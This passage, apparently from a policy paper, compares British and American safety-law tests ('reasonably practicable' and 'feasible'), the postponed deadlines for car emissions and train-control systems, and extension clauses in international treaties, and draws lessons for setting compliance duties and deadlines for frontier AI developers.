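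The distinction between average and better-informed employers also survived. A company that knows more than the rest of its industry must act sooner, even while the industry's usual precautions still meet official guidance. Frontier developers run their own tests for dangerous capabilities and often see the results before any regulator does, so they would find it hard to claim only average knowledge. The rule also gives companies a reason not to look for risks. Section 6 of the 1974 Act reduces that incentive for designers and manufacturers by imposing a duty to carry out research, which is not qualified by cost. An AI law that adopted the British test would need a similar duty.

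### The American test: what an industry can achieve

In the United States, "feasible" limits what a regulator may demand. Under the *Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970*, the Secretary of Labor sets standards for toxic materials and harmful physical agents through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Each standard must protect workers from material impairment of their health "to the extent feasible", even if they are exposed for their whole working lives. Employers must then meet the limit in the standard. The EU's AI Act later used a similar term, "technically feasible".

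The US Supreme Court interpreted the phrase in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), a challenge to OSHA's limits on cotton dust. The dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung, and estimates suggested that at least 35,000 current and former mill workers had its most disabling form. OSHA put the cost of compliance at $656.5 million. The industry wanted OSHA to show that the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to this cost.

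Justice Brennan, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, rejected the argument. He wrote that "feasible" means "capable of being done" and that Congress had already balanced costs against benefits by placing workers' health above every consideration except those that would make protecting it unachievable. OSHA still had to show that the dust posed a significant risk, but it then had to require as much protection as the industry could achieve. In *Sun Ship Inc* (1982), OSHRC, the federal commission that hears employers' challenges to safety citations, applied the same reading to the enforcement of a rule against an employer.

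The American test can be much stricter than the British one. Once an American regulator had shown a significant risk, it could require the £200,000 system in HSE's example if the industry was able to install it, whatever the ratio of cost to benefit. The American test can also be more lenient, because an industry may be unable to afford a safeguard that is well worth its cost.

Feasibility has a technological and an economic side. The cotton workers' union wanted a limit of 100 micrograms of dust per cubic metre of air. OSHA refused because the industry did not have the technology to meet it, and chose 200 for yarn manufacturing. It set a looser limit of 750 for weaving, partly because engineering controls there might not work even with massive spending. OSHA also found that some marginal employers might shut down but the industry as a whole would not be in economic danger, and the court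 accepted that finding. A consultant had concluded in a study that even a stricter standard, costing $2.7 billion, would not seriously threaten the industry.

OSHA's cost estimate was rough, partly because the industry had withheld some of its data. The court let OSHA rely on the best evidence available. That precedent would matter for AI because developers hold most of the information about what their safeguards cost.

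### Ten years for a lead smelter

The American test allows a regulator to require something that no company can yet do, if it gives companies enough time. OSHA did this in 1978, when it set a limit for lead of 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air. The industry and the unions both challenged the limit in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC v. Marshall* (1980), a standard is infeasible if companies physically cannot implement it, or if it would bankrupt a substantial number of firms in an industry. The court upheld most of the lead standard on that basis.

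Every industry had to meet the limit immediately, but could use respirators at first. OSHA phased in the duty to clean the air itself with ventilation, enclosed machinery and better working methods. According to the opinion published on Justia, primary smelters, which make lead from ore, had three years to get down to 100 micrograms and ten years to reach 50. Secondary smelters, which recycle scrap, had three years and five years to reach the same levels.

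The air around some primary smelters' sintering machines contained between 1,000 and 14,000 micrograms of lead per cubic meter. OSHA had evidence that companies could reach 100 by fitting known equipment to old machines, and it predicted that seven more years of technical progress would bring levels down to 50. The court accepted this prediction, partly because workers would have respirators if it proved wrong. In lead refining, one plant had consistently achieved levels between 50 and 100, and the court held that a single plant's success can be enough evidence for a whole industry. The court also refused to let companies benefit from not having tried. Secondary smelters had never put hoods over the saws they used to break up batteries, and the court blamed the industry's "sloth" for making it hard to predict what such controls would achieve.

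The lead timetable is a good model for safeguards that do not yet exist. A regulator could require frontier developers to meet an achievable level of security within three years and a higher one within ten, with temporary protection from the first day. Some lead duties started early. From 1 March 1979, OSHA could enforce the exposure limit, monitoring, training, medical checks and the removal of workers at risk (OSHA, 1981). However, AI may have no temporary protection equivalent to a respirator. A developer can restrict who uses a model while improving security, but that does little to stop a thief who takes the weights.

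The American approach also puts the burden of proof on the regulator, which cannot enforce a standard unless it shows that the standard is feasible. In Britain the burden is on the employer, who is guilty if it cannot prove its case. OSHA lost on pigment manufacturing and on brass and bronze smelting because it had no evidence that the controls would work there. It lost on shipbuilding and car manufacturing because it had not shown that one year was long enough. Six of the industries whose standards the court sent back were still disputing OSHA's revised findings before the D.C. Circuit (1991) more than a decade later.

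### Firms that lag behind

American courts judge feasibility by the industry because of a decision about asbestos. In 1972 the Secretary of Labor set a limit of two fibres per millilitre of air, but kept a limit of five until July 1976 to give employers time to adapt. The government's research institute had recommended a delay of only two years. Unions sued, arguing among other things that the Secretary should not have considered economic factors. In *Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson* (1974), Judge McGowan held for the D.C. Circuit that the Secretary could consider them, because Congress had not meant to protect workers by putting their employers out of business.

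McGowan wrote that feasibility should not give recalcitrant employers or industries a way to avoid the Act's reforms. A standard can be economically feasible even if it is a financial burden and reduces profit margins. It also need not guarantee that every employer will survive. It would be consistent with the Act for an employer to go under if it had "lagged behind the rest of the industry" in protecting its workers and, as a result, could not afford to comply as quickly as the others. The problem becomes more pressing as more of the industry is affected. If only a few leading firms could make the changes quickly, for example, a delay might be necessary to avoid making the industry more concentrated. The Secretary could also properly consider other damage to an industry's competitive structure or position, such as no longer being able to compete with imports or substitute products. McGowan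 offered these tentative examples to suggest how complex the question was, not as concrete cases of infeasibility.

This passage comes closer than any other in these cases to a competitor trigger, but it offers little to a single developer. A developer that had neglected security, and would now lose the race if it caught up, would be in the position of McGowan's lagging employer. A group of developers, however, could use the passage to ask a regulator for a later date, arguing that only the two or three richest companies could comply quickly or that foreign models would take the market. The regulator would have to consider these claims for the industry as a whole, give reasons and defend the new date in court. Even this argument might fail, because the Supreme Court left open in *Donovan* whether a standard is feasible if it threatens the long-term profitability and competitiveness of an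 entire industry.

McGowan also saw that relief can reward a company for failing to comply. In a footnote he discussed *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a case about car emissions. The three largest American carmakers were so important to the economy that any one of them could probably have obtained weaker limits by failing to meet the existing ones. If its rivals had already installed emission controls, that carmaker would gain an advantage, because the controls made cars less efficient to run. The court in that case had therefore wanted to be sure, before the standards took effect, that all the major producers could meet them. A regulator that expects to relax its requirements for a large AI developer should do so before other developers have paid for their safeguards.

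McGowan accepted that the delay might expose asbestos workers to some additional risk, but only where an industry needed the time. The evidence suggested that some industries could meet the lower limit almost immediately and others within two years, yet the Secretary had given them all until 1976. The court told him to reconsider the uniform date or explain it. It did not ask for a separate date for each employer, which it thought might be impracticable.

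### Whose resources count?

Guidance from Britain's HSE says that whether a particular company can afford a safeguard is "not a legitimate factor" in assessing its cost, and neither is the financial viability of a particular project. HSE says it must give companies a level playing field, so it cannot take their size or financial position into account. It acknowledges that the courts have the final word, but its guidance fits the test in *Edwards*, which weighs the sacrifice against the risk and does not mention the owner's wealth.

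In the United States, the industry's resources count when OSHA writes a standard. Congress considered poorer companies and chose to help them pay, by making small businesses eligible for government loans to meet the new standards. An employer can also obtain a temporary extension if it lacks specialist staff, equipment or finished building work. Each extension lasts a year at most, and the employer can renew it only twice. The congressional report quoted in *Donovan* expressly excluded economic hardship as a ground for an extension. Congress's concern about competition favoured strict rules. A Senate report observed that many employers could not invest in safety and survive unless the law made their rivals do the same.

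The table compares two companies that create the same risk, one poor and one rich. The first row applies the Covenant's wording to them as if they were states.

| Test | The poor company | The rich company |
|---|---|---|
| "To the maximum of its available resources" | It may do less for now, if it can show that it put safety first and is still making progress. | It must do more, and its duty grows with its wealth. |
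| "So far as is reasonably practicable" (Britain) | It must install every safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk, even if it cannot afford to. | It owes exactly the same safeguards, and may refuse a grossly disproportionate one that it could easily buy. |
| "To the extent feasible" (United States) | It must meet the industry's standard by the industry's date, and may have to close if it cannot. | It must meet the same standard, and the standard does not require it to go further. |

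One qualification to the American row is that an employer's own circumstances can still matter when the government seeks an order against it. OSHRC's *Smith Steel Casting Company* describes a case in which a judge ordered a foundry to install engineering controls. In 1986, a federal appeals court set the order aside because there was too little evidence that the controls were economically feasible, and sent the case back for more evidence.

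For AI developers, the choice between these tests matters most when a small company trains a dangerous model. California reserves its fullest duties for developers with large revenues. HSE's approach would instead give two developers the same duty if the theft of their models would do the same harm and the safeguards cost the same. A developer could not gain relief by spending its security budget on computing power. Some small companies therefore could not lawfully train such models at all. Lending them the money for safeguards, as under the American statute, is one way to soften that result without weakening the safeguards.

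## What happened when statutory safety deadlines were postponed?

The United States Congress has twice ordered an industry to install a safety technology by a fixed date and then allowed it more time. In 1970 it told carmakers to cut two of the main pollutants in car exhaust by 90%, and in 2008 it told railways to fit a system that stops a train when the driver fails to. Both industries finished five or six years late. The harm from the delay depended largely on what the companies had to do in the meantime.

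### A one-year escape clause for carmakers

Congress had reason to distrust the carmakers. The Department of Justice had sued the four largest in 1969 for conspiring to delay emission controls, and the case ended in a settlement, according to the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-604* (1970), which amended the Clean Air Act, set emission limits and let the companies choose how to meet them. From the 1975 model year, new cars could emit no more than a tenth of the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) that the 1970 limits allowed. Companies risked a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car they sold in breach.

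The law also contained a deferral clause. From January 1972, a manufacturer could ask the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the limits for one year. He had 60 days to hold a public hearing and decide, and he could agree only if he found that:

- the suspension was essential to the public interest, or to public health or welfare;
- the industry had made "all good faith efforts" to meet the limits;
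- the applicant had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough;
- neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences, which the law required, nor any other information indicated that the technology was available.

If he agreed to a suspension, he had to set interim limits as strict as available technology allowed, taking account of cost. A suspension could last no more than a year, so the deadline could move no later than the 1976 model year. None of the conditions concerned what competitors were doing.

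Five companies applied in March and April 1972. Time's *Environment* reported that Henry Ford II said his company could not meet the limits and that the timetable would shut down most American car operations. The test results supported the companies' case. EPA had data from 500 vehicles, and only one, a Chrysler, had met the limits. None had run the 50,000 miles over which a car had to meet them. The National Academy had reported in January that the necessary technology was not available. EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, still refused the applications on 12 May 1972. He predicted that the companies could refine the catalytic converter, a device that burns off pollutants in the exhaust, in time for 1975.

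### Proving that a technology is not ready

Ruckelshaus predicted a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor. For Ford's hydrocarbons, EPA used an average factor of 0.80, which meant that the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams per mile at 50,000 miles by EPA's factor, well within the limit of 0.41, but 0.75 grams by the Academy's. General Motors (GM) had done little testing of the converter that EPA preferred, so EPA took GM cars with no converter and calculated how they would perform with one that had mostly been fitted to Fords.

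Four of the companies challenged the refusal, and in February 1973 Judge Leventhal sent it back to EPA. He held that because the companies had the test data, they had to prove the technology was unavailable, but only on the balance of probabilities, and their results met that standard. EPA could answer those results with a prediction if it showed that its method was reliable, but it had left too many assumptions unexplained and given no margin of error. A regulator that wanted to refuse a frontier developer more time would face the same task. The developer would hold most of the evidence, so the regulator would need enough technical staff to defend its own forecast.

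Leventhal set the standard of proof by comparing the harm each kind of mistake would do. If EPA gave the companies a year they turned out not to need, air quality would suffer little, since the 1974 limits had already made new cars much cleaner and one model year is a small share of the cars on the road. If EPA refused and the companies then failed, it would have to stop them selling cars or relax the limits. Leventhal thought no official would ever close an industry on which about one in seven American jobs depended, so EPA would relax the limits at the last minute.

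George Allen, an EPA official on the hearing panel, had compared the same two mistakes and reached the opposite view. He argued that EPA could correct a mistaken refusal when the companies applied again, but probably could not correct a mistaken suspension.

Leventhal replied that late relief would punish whichever company had prepared best, a point Judge McGowan later took up in the asbestos case. On the evidence before Leventhal, the best-prepared company was Ford, which was ahead of GM. He also declined to exempt International Harvester alone, partly because its light trucks would then have been cheaper and probably more powerful than those of rivals that complied. He ruled instead that the limits did not cover any manufacturer's light trucks. On this reasoning, a company is not entitled to delay compliance because a rival is unprepared.

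It can also be hard to tell which company is ahead. Two months after the judgment, EPA had newer figures that put GM well ahead of Ford.

Leventhal's comparison of mistakes works for car exhaust because the harm builds up slowly and an extra year adds only a little. But a thief who copies a frontier model's weights during a one-year postponement still has them when it ends, which makes Allen's argument much stronger. Leventhal said that the standard of proof must reflect the nature and consequences of a mistake, so for model theft his method would justify asking a developer for more proof than the carmakers had to give.

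### The extra year and its conditions

Ruckelshaus held more than two weeks of new hearings and found that the technology had advanced quickly. Six GM cars had now completed 50,000 miles; three met the limits and two almost did. In his decision of 11 April 1973, printed in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), he estimated how much of its usual range, measured by sales, each company could get through EPA's tests: at least 93% for GM, 55% for Ford, 26% for American Motors and International Harvester, and none for Chrysler. The industry total of 66% would not meet the demand for new cars.

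Ruckelshaus was more worried about production. The industry would need over ten million converters in the first year and had no significant experience mass-producing them. He wrote that he might have discounted this argument if it had come only from carmakers, who wanted the delay. But Walker Manufacturing, which made converter parts, gave the same warning in the strongest terms, even though a delay would cost it sales. A regulator could similarly test an AI developer's claims by asking the companies that would sell it the safeguards.

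Ruckelshaus granted the suspension and set two interim limits, one for California and a looser one for the rest of the country.

| Limit for new cars | Hydrocarbons (grams per mile) | Carbon monoxide (grams per mile) | Reduction from an uncontrolled car |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 8.7 | 87 | none |
| 1974, federal | 3.0 | 28 | 66–68% |
| 1975, interim, outside California | 1.5 | 15 | 83% |
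| 1975, interim, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 90% |
| 1975, as Congress had required | 0.41 | 3.4 | 95–96% |

Most models could meet the national limit without a converter, but in California practically every car with a conventional engine would need one. Each company therefore had to learn to mass-produce converters for its whole range, but mistakes would do limited damage because California bought about a tenth of the country's new cars. Ruckelshaus had considered a single, stricter national limit and rejected it because a company with a slight technical lead might have needed few converters, while one that lagged might have had to fit them to every car it made.

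Every Honda that EPA tested had already met the 1975 limits easily, with a new engine that needed no converter. Ruckelshaus agreed with the National Academy that this engine seemed superior, but other manufacturers would have needed well over five years to retool for it. He argued that imposing strict limits as soon as they were feasible was the best way to spread better technology, because Honda could then show its strength in the market, but his decision delayed that advantage outside California.

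All sides promptly condemned the compromise, according to *The auto pollution muddle* (White, 1973). But even outside California, it halved the emissions allowed from a new car compared with the year before.

### Three extensions and a new law

The one-year limit on suspensions applied to EPA but not to Congress, which postponed the standards again in 1974. By March 1975, according to an article in the Congressional Record (1975), EPA was considering another suspension, this time for 1977 models. The argument for delay had changed by then. Hearings had established that the converters carmakers were now fitting produced sulphuric acid, according to the White House (1975).

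EPA and Congress between them extended the deadline three times, to the 1978 model year, and the Environmental Law Reporter (1977) noted that the carmakers would not meet that date either. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 then postponed the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 models and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981 models, and loosened the nitrogen oxides limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

Leventhal had stressed that his ruling did not support further suspensions, since Congress had meant the 1976 date to be absolute. A later Congress was still free to change it. A long-stop date in any statute can stop a regulator from granting endless extensions, but the legislature can always move it, as the EU did with its rules for high-risk AI.

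### A stricter rule for power stations

The 1970 law gave power companies much less scope to postpone compliance. Each state had to draw up a plan to make its air safe to breathe within three years of EPA's approval. Missouri's plan limited sulphur dioxide, and Union Electric, which ran three coal-fired plants around St Louis, obtained one-year exemptions from the state. In May 1974, after two of these had expired, EPA told the company that its plants were breaking the limits. Union Electric asked a court to review EPA's approval of the whole plan, arguing that technical and economic difficulties made compliance impossible.

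In *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Union Electric. Justice Marshall wrote that Congress intended claims of infeasibility to be "wholly foreign" to EPA's review of a state plan. A Senate committee had said that existing polluters should either meet the standard or close. Marshall observed that no plan is literally infeasible, because a plant that cannot comply can always shut down. He accepted that forcing companies to develop new technology carried risks, but Congress had weighed them and decided that dirty air was worse.

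Infeasibility still mattered, but the company had to raise it elsewhere. It could ask the state for more lenient treatment in the plan, or for an exemption. The state's governor could ask EPA for a two-year extension when submitting the plan, or later for a one-year postponement. For the postponement, the company had to have tried in good faith to comply, lack the necessary technology and limit the harm to public health in the meantime. The plant's continued operation also had to be essential to national security or to public health or welfare.

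A carmaker could apply to EPA directly, whereas a power company generally needed its state's support to get more time. The state had reason to be careful because its air still had to meet the same national standard. If it let one plant emit more, it might have to make others emit less, and their owners would object. An AI law has no obvious equivalent of this shared limit, so a developer's rivals might well support its request for delay, expecting to benefit from the same relief.

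### Automatic braking on the railways

In September 2008, a commuter train and a freight train collided head-on in Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people. Within weeks, Congress required railroads to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or certain dangerous chemicals. The system automatically slows or stops a train to prevent collisions, derailments caused by speeding, and movements into work zones or through wrongly set switches.

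Railways had to equip their locomotives and track, make the parts work together and test the result. Each train's equipment also had to work on other railways' lines. The industry complained that suppliers were scarce and that approval for its radio antennas was slow. As the deadline approached, large freight railways warned that they would stop passenger trains and chemical shipments on unequipped lines, because running them would be illegal. In October 2015, Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed further extensions up to the end of 2020.

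To qualify for those last two years under the *Positive Train Control Enforcement and Implementation Act of 2015*, a railway had to install all its equipment, acquire the radio spectrum it needed and train its staff by the end of 2018. It also had to submit a new schedule and certify that it would meet it. The largest freight railways and Amtrak, the national passenger railway, had to have the system working, or under test on trains in normal service, across most of the territory where the law required it. A smaller railway had to have begun such tests on at least one section or met substitute criteria set by the Federal Railroad Administration, the industry's regulator.

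In early 2018, two years after the original deadline, positive train control was working on only 45% of freight-owned track and 24% of passenger-owned track, according to the Lincoln Daily News' *Two-thirds of U.S. commuter railroads may not meet crash technology deadline*. In June, about half of the 40 railways covered by the law were still installing equipment, although the largest freight lines and Amtrak were further ahead, according to *Positive Train Control* (2018), testimony by the GAO, Congress's audit office. Only eight railways, all commuter lines, expected to manage without an extension, according to Route Fifty's *Decade-Old Rail Safety Measure Will Take Longer to Implement* (2018).

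Almost all the others received the full two years. By the end of 2019, more than three-quarters of the railways were running advanced tests or had the system working on their own tracks, according to Progressive Railroading's *GAO* (2020). In the last days of 2020, the regulator announced that the system was operating on every required line, about 57,500 miles.

Five people died in two Amtrak crashes after the original 2015 deadline for positive train control. In December 2017 a train took a bend too fast in Washington State, killing three passengers, and in February 2018 another hit a parked freight train in South Carolina, killing two of the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, said that positive train control could have prevented both, according to the Lincoln Daily News. An earlier derailment in Philadelphia, which killed eight people in May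 2015, happened before the deadline. Keeping the 2015 deadline might not have saved the five people who died later, because the railways would not have been ready. They might have stopped some trains, moving passengers onto more dangerous roads, or kept running them and paid the fines.

### Which conditions kept the work going?

The railway conditions were useful because an inspector could check whether they had been met. A railway that wanted only the extension still had to buy the equipment, install it and, in most cases, start testing. The conditions also exposed the slowest railways early. GAO compared the 29 commuter railways' own schedules with the time the work usually took, and found that as many as two-thirds might not have allowed enough time to meet the deadline or to qualify for an extension through testing. The Federal Railroad Administration (2018) listed the twelve railways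 that, on 31 March, were most at risk of both missing the deadline and failing to qualify for an extension. About three months before the deadline, a U.S. Senate hearing (2018) was told that nine commuter railways were still at risk of not qualifying.

The regulator weakened this effect by being unclear. GAO found that it had not systematically told the railways how it would handle extensions. In early October 2018, only eight of 28 commuter railways had begun testing in normal service, according to Progressive Railroading's *GAO* (2018). Yet almost every railway that needed an extension soon had one, so some must have started tests in the last few weeks or qualified under the substitute criteria. A condition for extensions is weaker when the regulator can replace it.

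The interim limits had the most effect on carmakers, because they applied from a fixed date and forced every company to build converters, whether or not it had tried hard before. The "good faith" condition was much harder to apply, as Chrysler's case shows. In each of the three years after the law passed, Chrysler had spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emission control as Ford or GM, and about a third as much for each dollar of sales. Engelhard, a supplier, alleged that Chrysler had refused to buy its converters partly because Engelhard had testified too eagerly that they worked. EPA demanded six volumes of documents and held two more days of hearings to investigate.

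If EPA had found that Chrysler acted in bad faith, it would have had to refuse the company a suspension of the original limits. EPA estimated that none of Chrysler's cars could have met those limits, so a refusal would have closed one of the country's three largest carmakers. Instead, the interim limits applied to Chrysler's cars as they did to any others. A regulator can enforce a good-faith requirement only if it can impose a smaller penalty, such as a fine or a shorter extension.

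### Did companies slow down because they expected more time?

Environmentalists feared that without a firm deadline carmakers would "stall endlessly", as Time put it. Some evidence suggests that firmness helped. After Ruckelshaus refused the suspension in May 1972, Chrysler's officials showed what he later called a considerable sense of urgency about choosing a converter and committing to production, though they then put off the decision and spent the summer evaluating a cheaper type. GM and Ford cut short their usual design and testing procedures so they could still equip every 1975 car. Most of the progress Ruckelshaus reported in 1973 came in the eleven months after his refusal, when the companies could not be sure of winning in court.

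The expectation of relief cannot explain everything. GM, Ford and Chrysler all faced the same deadline and the same escape clause, but Chrysler invested far less than the other two. Size may have been the reason, since American Motors, smaller still, spent about as much as Chrysler relative to its market share. The railways also differed by size, with the largest freight companies well ahead of most commuter lines. If Congress had underestimated how hard the work was, that would also have led to late projects, repeated requests and extensions for nearly everyone.

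Neither case includes similar companies that faced a similar deadline with no hope of an extension, so a researcher can't separate these explanations from these cases alone. The government also extended the deadline in both cases, so neither can be used to estimate how often a firm deadline succeeds.

Americans could not do without new cars or trains for long, and both industries used the threat of a shutdown to get more time. Frontier AI developers may have less of this leverage, because a developer that has to hold back its next model can keep selling its current one. A regulator could therefore refuse an extension without cutting off the public. Refusing would be harder if a government came to see the next model as essential to national security, which was one of the grounds on which a power station could get its extra year.

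## How do treaties let some states comply later or do less?

Congress could give carmakers and railways more time because it had set their deadlines itself. A state that wants more time under a treaty depends on the other parties, so negotiators often write allowances into the text beforehand. Treaties on nuclear power, the ozone layer, landmines and chemical weapons each use a different method.

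### Improve the reactor or close it

States adopted the *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published by the Centre for International Law, when many reactors were already running. Article 6 covers plants that already exist when the convention takes effect for a state. The state must have their safety reviewed as soon as possible and, where necessary, ensure that "all reasonably practicable improvements are made as a matter of urgency". If a plant cannot be upgraded, "plans should be implemented to shut down" the plant as soon as practically possible. The timing of the shutdown may take into account the country's whole energy situation, the alternatives, and the social, environmental and economic impact.

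Cost can therefore limit the improvements and delay the closure, but it does not entitle a state to run an unsafe plant indefinitely. Britain's "reasonably practicable" test, as HSE reads it, has no similar fallback of closure for a risk that is essential to the business. However, the convention's wording on closure is weaker than its wording on improvements, which the state "shall" ensure, because plans for closure only "should" go ahead. A country that depends on one old plant could also cite its energy situation to delay closure for many years.

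Article 15 combines a qualifier with a fixed limit. States must keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable, and nobody may receive more than the national dose limit, however expensive the protection. Each state sets that limit itself.

Each state also judges its own progress, and the convention gives no international body the power to close a plant. States report before review meetings, held at least every three years, and the other parties can discuss the reports and ask for clarification. A document on the treaty printed by the U.S. Congress expressed the hope that self-improvement and periodic review would bring every party to a higher level of safety over time.

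After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment to strengthen the convention. The United States and Russia opposed it, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*. Their officials thought it would be divisive to make all countries follow the European Union's new rules on upgrading old reactors. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's official summary (IAEA, 2015), the parties could not reach consensus on the amendment and unanimously recommended a declaration instead.

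The IAEA's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (2015) calls for new plants to be designed to avoid large or early releases of radioactive material. For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements "in a timely manner". That timetable is looser than "as a matter of urgency", and the principles guide the parties only "as appropriate". The declaration is also not legally binding, as World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change* notes. Still, it made the reviews more useful, because each national report should now include the improvements a state has identified for its existing plants and its plans for making them.

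Article 6 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety would adapt quite well to AI models already in use. A government could require a developer to review a model, urgently make every practicable improvement, and withdraw the model if those improvements were not enough. Withdrawing a model is usually much easier than replacing a power station, so there would be less reason to allow a slow shutdown.

### Ten extra years, and money to use them

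The Montreal Protocol (1987) restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 5 gives a grace period to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled substances per person per year. Such a country is "entitled to delay for ten years its compliance" with the original controls. It does not have to show hardship or apply for permission.

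Developed countries had to phase out CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, apart from a few essential uses. The gap grew beyond ten years because the parties brought forward the developed countries' date. Developing countries also had interim targets, which required them to freeze their use of CFCs in 1999, halve it by 2005 and cut it by 85% by 2007.

Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol limited how far a country could exploit the delay, because a country that used more than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person no longer qualified. Countries below that limit still had an incentive to use more CFCs between 1995 and 1997, because their average use in those years set the level of the freeze and the starting point for their cuts.

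In 1990 the parties added a fund, paid for by developed countries, to cover the agreed extra costs of compliance. Article 5 says that developing countries' capacity to comply, and their implementation of the controls, "will depend upon" effective financial co-operation and the transfer of technology. But their duties do not lapse automatically if the money fails to arrive. A country must first take all practicable steps, then notify the treaty's secretariat that it cannot comply because support was inadequate. The parties consider the case at their next meeting and decide what to do. Until then, nobody can start the non-compliance procedure against that country.

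This relief depends on what other states do, but it differs from a competitor trigger, which would excuse a developer that could still comply. When donors fail to deliver, a developing country loses the means of compliance they had promised. Even then, it gets only a hearing and temporary protection from the compliance procedure.

The grace period for ozone-depleting chemicals was tolerable because the damage builds up with the total quantity released, and the countries that received it had each used little per person. A similar AI clause might give more time to states with very little computing power. Extra time would be much harder to justify for a state where one company could train a dangerous model, because a single accident or theft might cause most of the harm.

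### Asking the other parties for more time

The Mine Ban Convention (1997) sets the same period for every state. Under Article 5, a state must clear its mined areas "as soon as possible but not later than ten years" after the convention takes effect for it. In the meantime, it must mark, monitor and fence the areas it has identified to keep civilians out. This interim duty protects people until the main duty is met, as respirators do under the American lead standard.

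A state that expects to miss its date can ask the other parties for up to ten more years. It must say how much time it needs and give its reasons, including the work it has done, the money and technology available, and the circumstances that prevent it from finishing. It must also describe the humanitarian, social, economic and environmental effects of the delay. The parties decide by a majority of those voting. A state can ask again, but it must report what it did during the previous extension.

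The parties first considered requests for more time in November 2008. They granted extensions of varying lengths to all 15 states that asked. Zimbabwe, for example, asked for 22 months to survey its minefields before proposing a longer plan.

Britain received the full ten-year extension for the Falkland Islands, where it had not yet begun clearing mines under the convention. Extensions were unlikely to have been intended for a rich country with small, fenced minefields. But Britain had to explain the delay publicly when it requested one, and clearance began in 2009. It needed a second extension and finished in 2020.

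A majority vote among states is a weak check on extensions for mine clearance, because many of the voters may need an extension themselves one day and refusing one does not remove any mines. The process is probably better at getting states to produce a plan than at refusing them time. A treaty on frontier AI would have a further problem because only a few states have frontier developers, and those states may be rivals. They might trade extensions or refuse them for strategic reasons.

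### The date that Russia and the United States missed

The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) has the strictest deadline of the four. It took effect on 29 April 1997 and gave its original parties ten years to destroy their chemical weapons, with interim targets of 1%, 20% and 45%. The parties could extend the final date, but "in no case" beyond a long-stop date of 29 April 2012, 15 years after the convention took effect.

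| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Declared stockpile | about 40,000 tonnes | about 28,000 tonnes |
| Original deadline | 29 April 2007 | 29 April 2007 |
| Last date the convention allowed | 29 April 2012 | 29 April 2012 |
| Destruction completed | 27 September 2017 | 7 July 2023 |
| Time past the last date | about 5 years 5 months | about 11 years 2 months |

Safety concerns caused part of the American delay. People who lived near depots in Colorado and Kentucky objected to incineration, so the government built plants that neutralised the chemicals by other means. Burning the weapons to meet the deadline would have exposed those communities to a risk they did not accept.

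By 2011 the parties knew that both countries would miss the final date. They decided that destruction should continue under international inspection, with planned completion dates and regular progress reports. Only Iran voted against the decision. The parties could have treated the delay as a serious breach, but penalties would not have destroyed the weapons any faster, and the two countries held by far the largest declared stockpiles.

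Both countries missed the long-stop date, but it helped keep pressure on them. They stayed in the convention, remained under inspection and destroyed everything they had declared. The Montreal Protocol gave extra time to the countries that had contributed least to the problem, while this convention gave it to the two that had the most to destroy. A deadline for securing AI models could likewise end up giving extra time to the United States and China, since they would have the most work to do and would be the hardest states to penalise.

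### Care that grows with capability

A state's duties can also vary with its means even where no treaty provides for it. Customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally, requires a state to take appropriate care, known as due diligence, to prevent significant harm to the environment beyond its borders. The International Court of Justice applied this standard to greenhouse gas emissions in its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*.

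The court held that the standard is stringent because the threat from climate change is serious. What a state must do depends on factors including scientific knowledge, the relevant international rules, and the state's resources and capabilities. A rich country with advanced technology must do more than a poor one, and a country must do more as it develops. The court also held that limited means do not justify undue delay or a general exemption.

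Due diligence requires different conduct from states with different means. In this it is similar to the duty in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights to act "to the maximum of its available resources", but the covenant lets a state work gradually towards a goal, whereas due diligence applies in full from the start. A poor state that does everything its means allow has complied, even if harm still occurs.

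The court held that a state can be responsible for its own failure to take care over climate change, even though others have also failed. It rejected the argument that no single state can be held responsible because many contribute to the problem.

The opinion is not binding, and the court did not consider AI. Applying its reasoning to AI would require arguing that states have a similar duty to prevent cross-border harm from models trained in their territory. If they do, the states with frontier developers would be least able to plead limited means, since they have the most money and expertise.

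### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024), varies its duties mainly by risk. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention aims to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 1(2) requires each party to adopt or maintain appropriate measures, which must be "graduated and differentiated" according to how severe and how likely the harm is.

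These words do not mention money, technical capacity or time, although they might look like a progressive implementation clause. If a poor state and a rich state use the same system to decide who receives welfare payments, and the risk to people is the same, the clause gives the poor state no reason to do less. Article 26 likewise requires every party to ensure that its oversight bodies have the powers, expertise and resources they need. The clause does allow a state to do less about a low-risk system, but the state should have to do more if that system becomes more dangerous.

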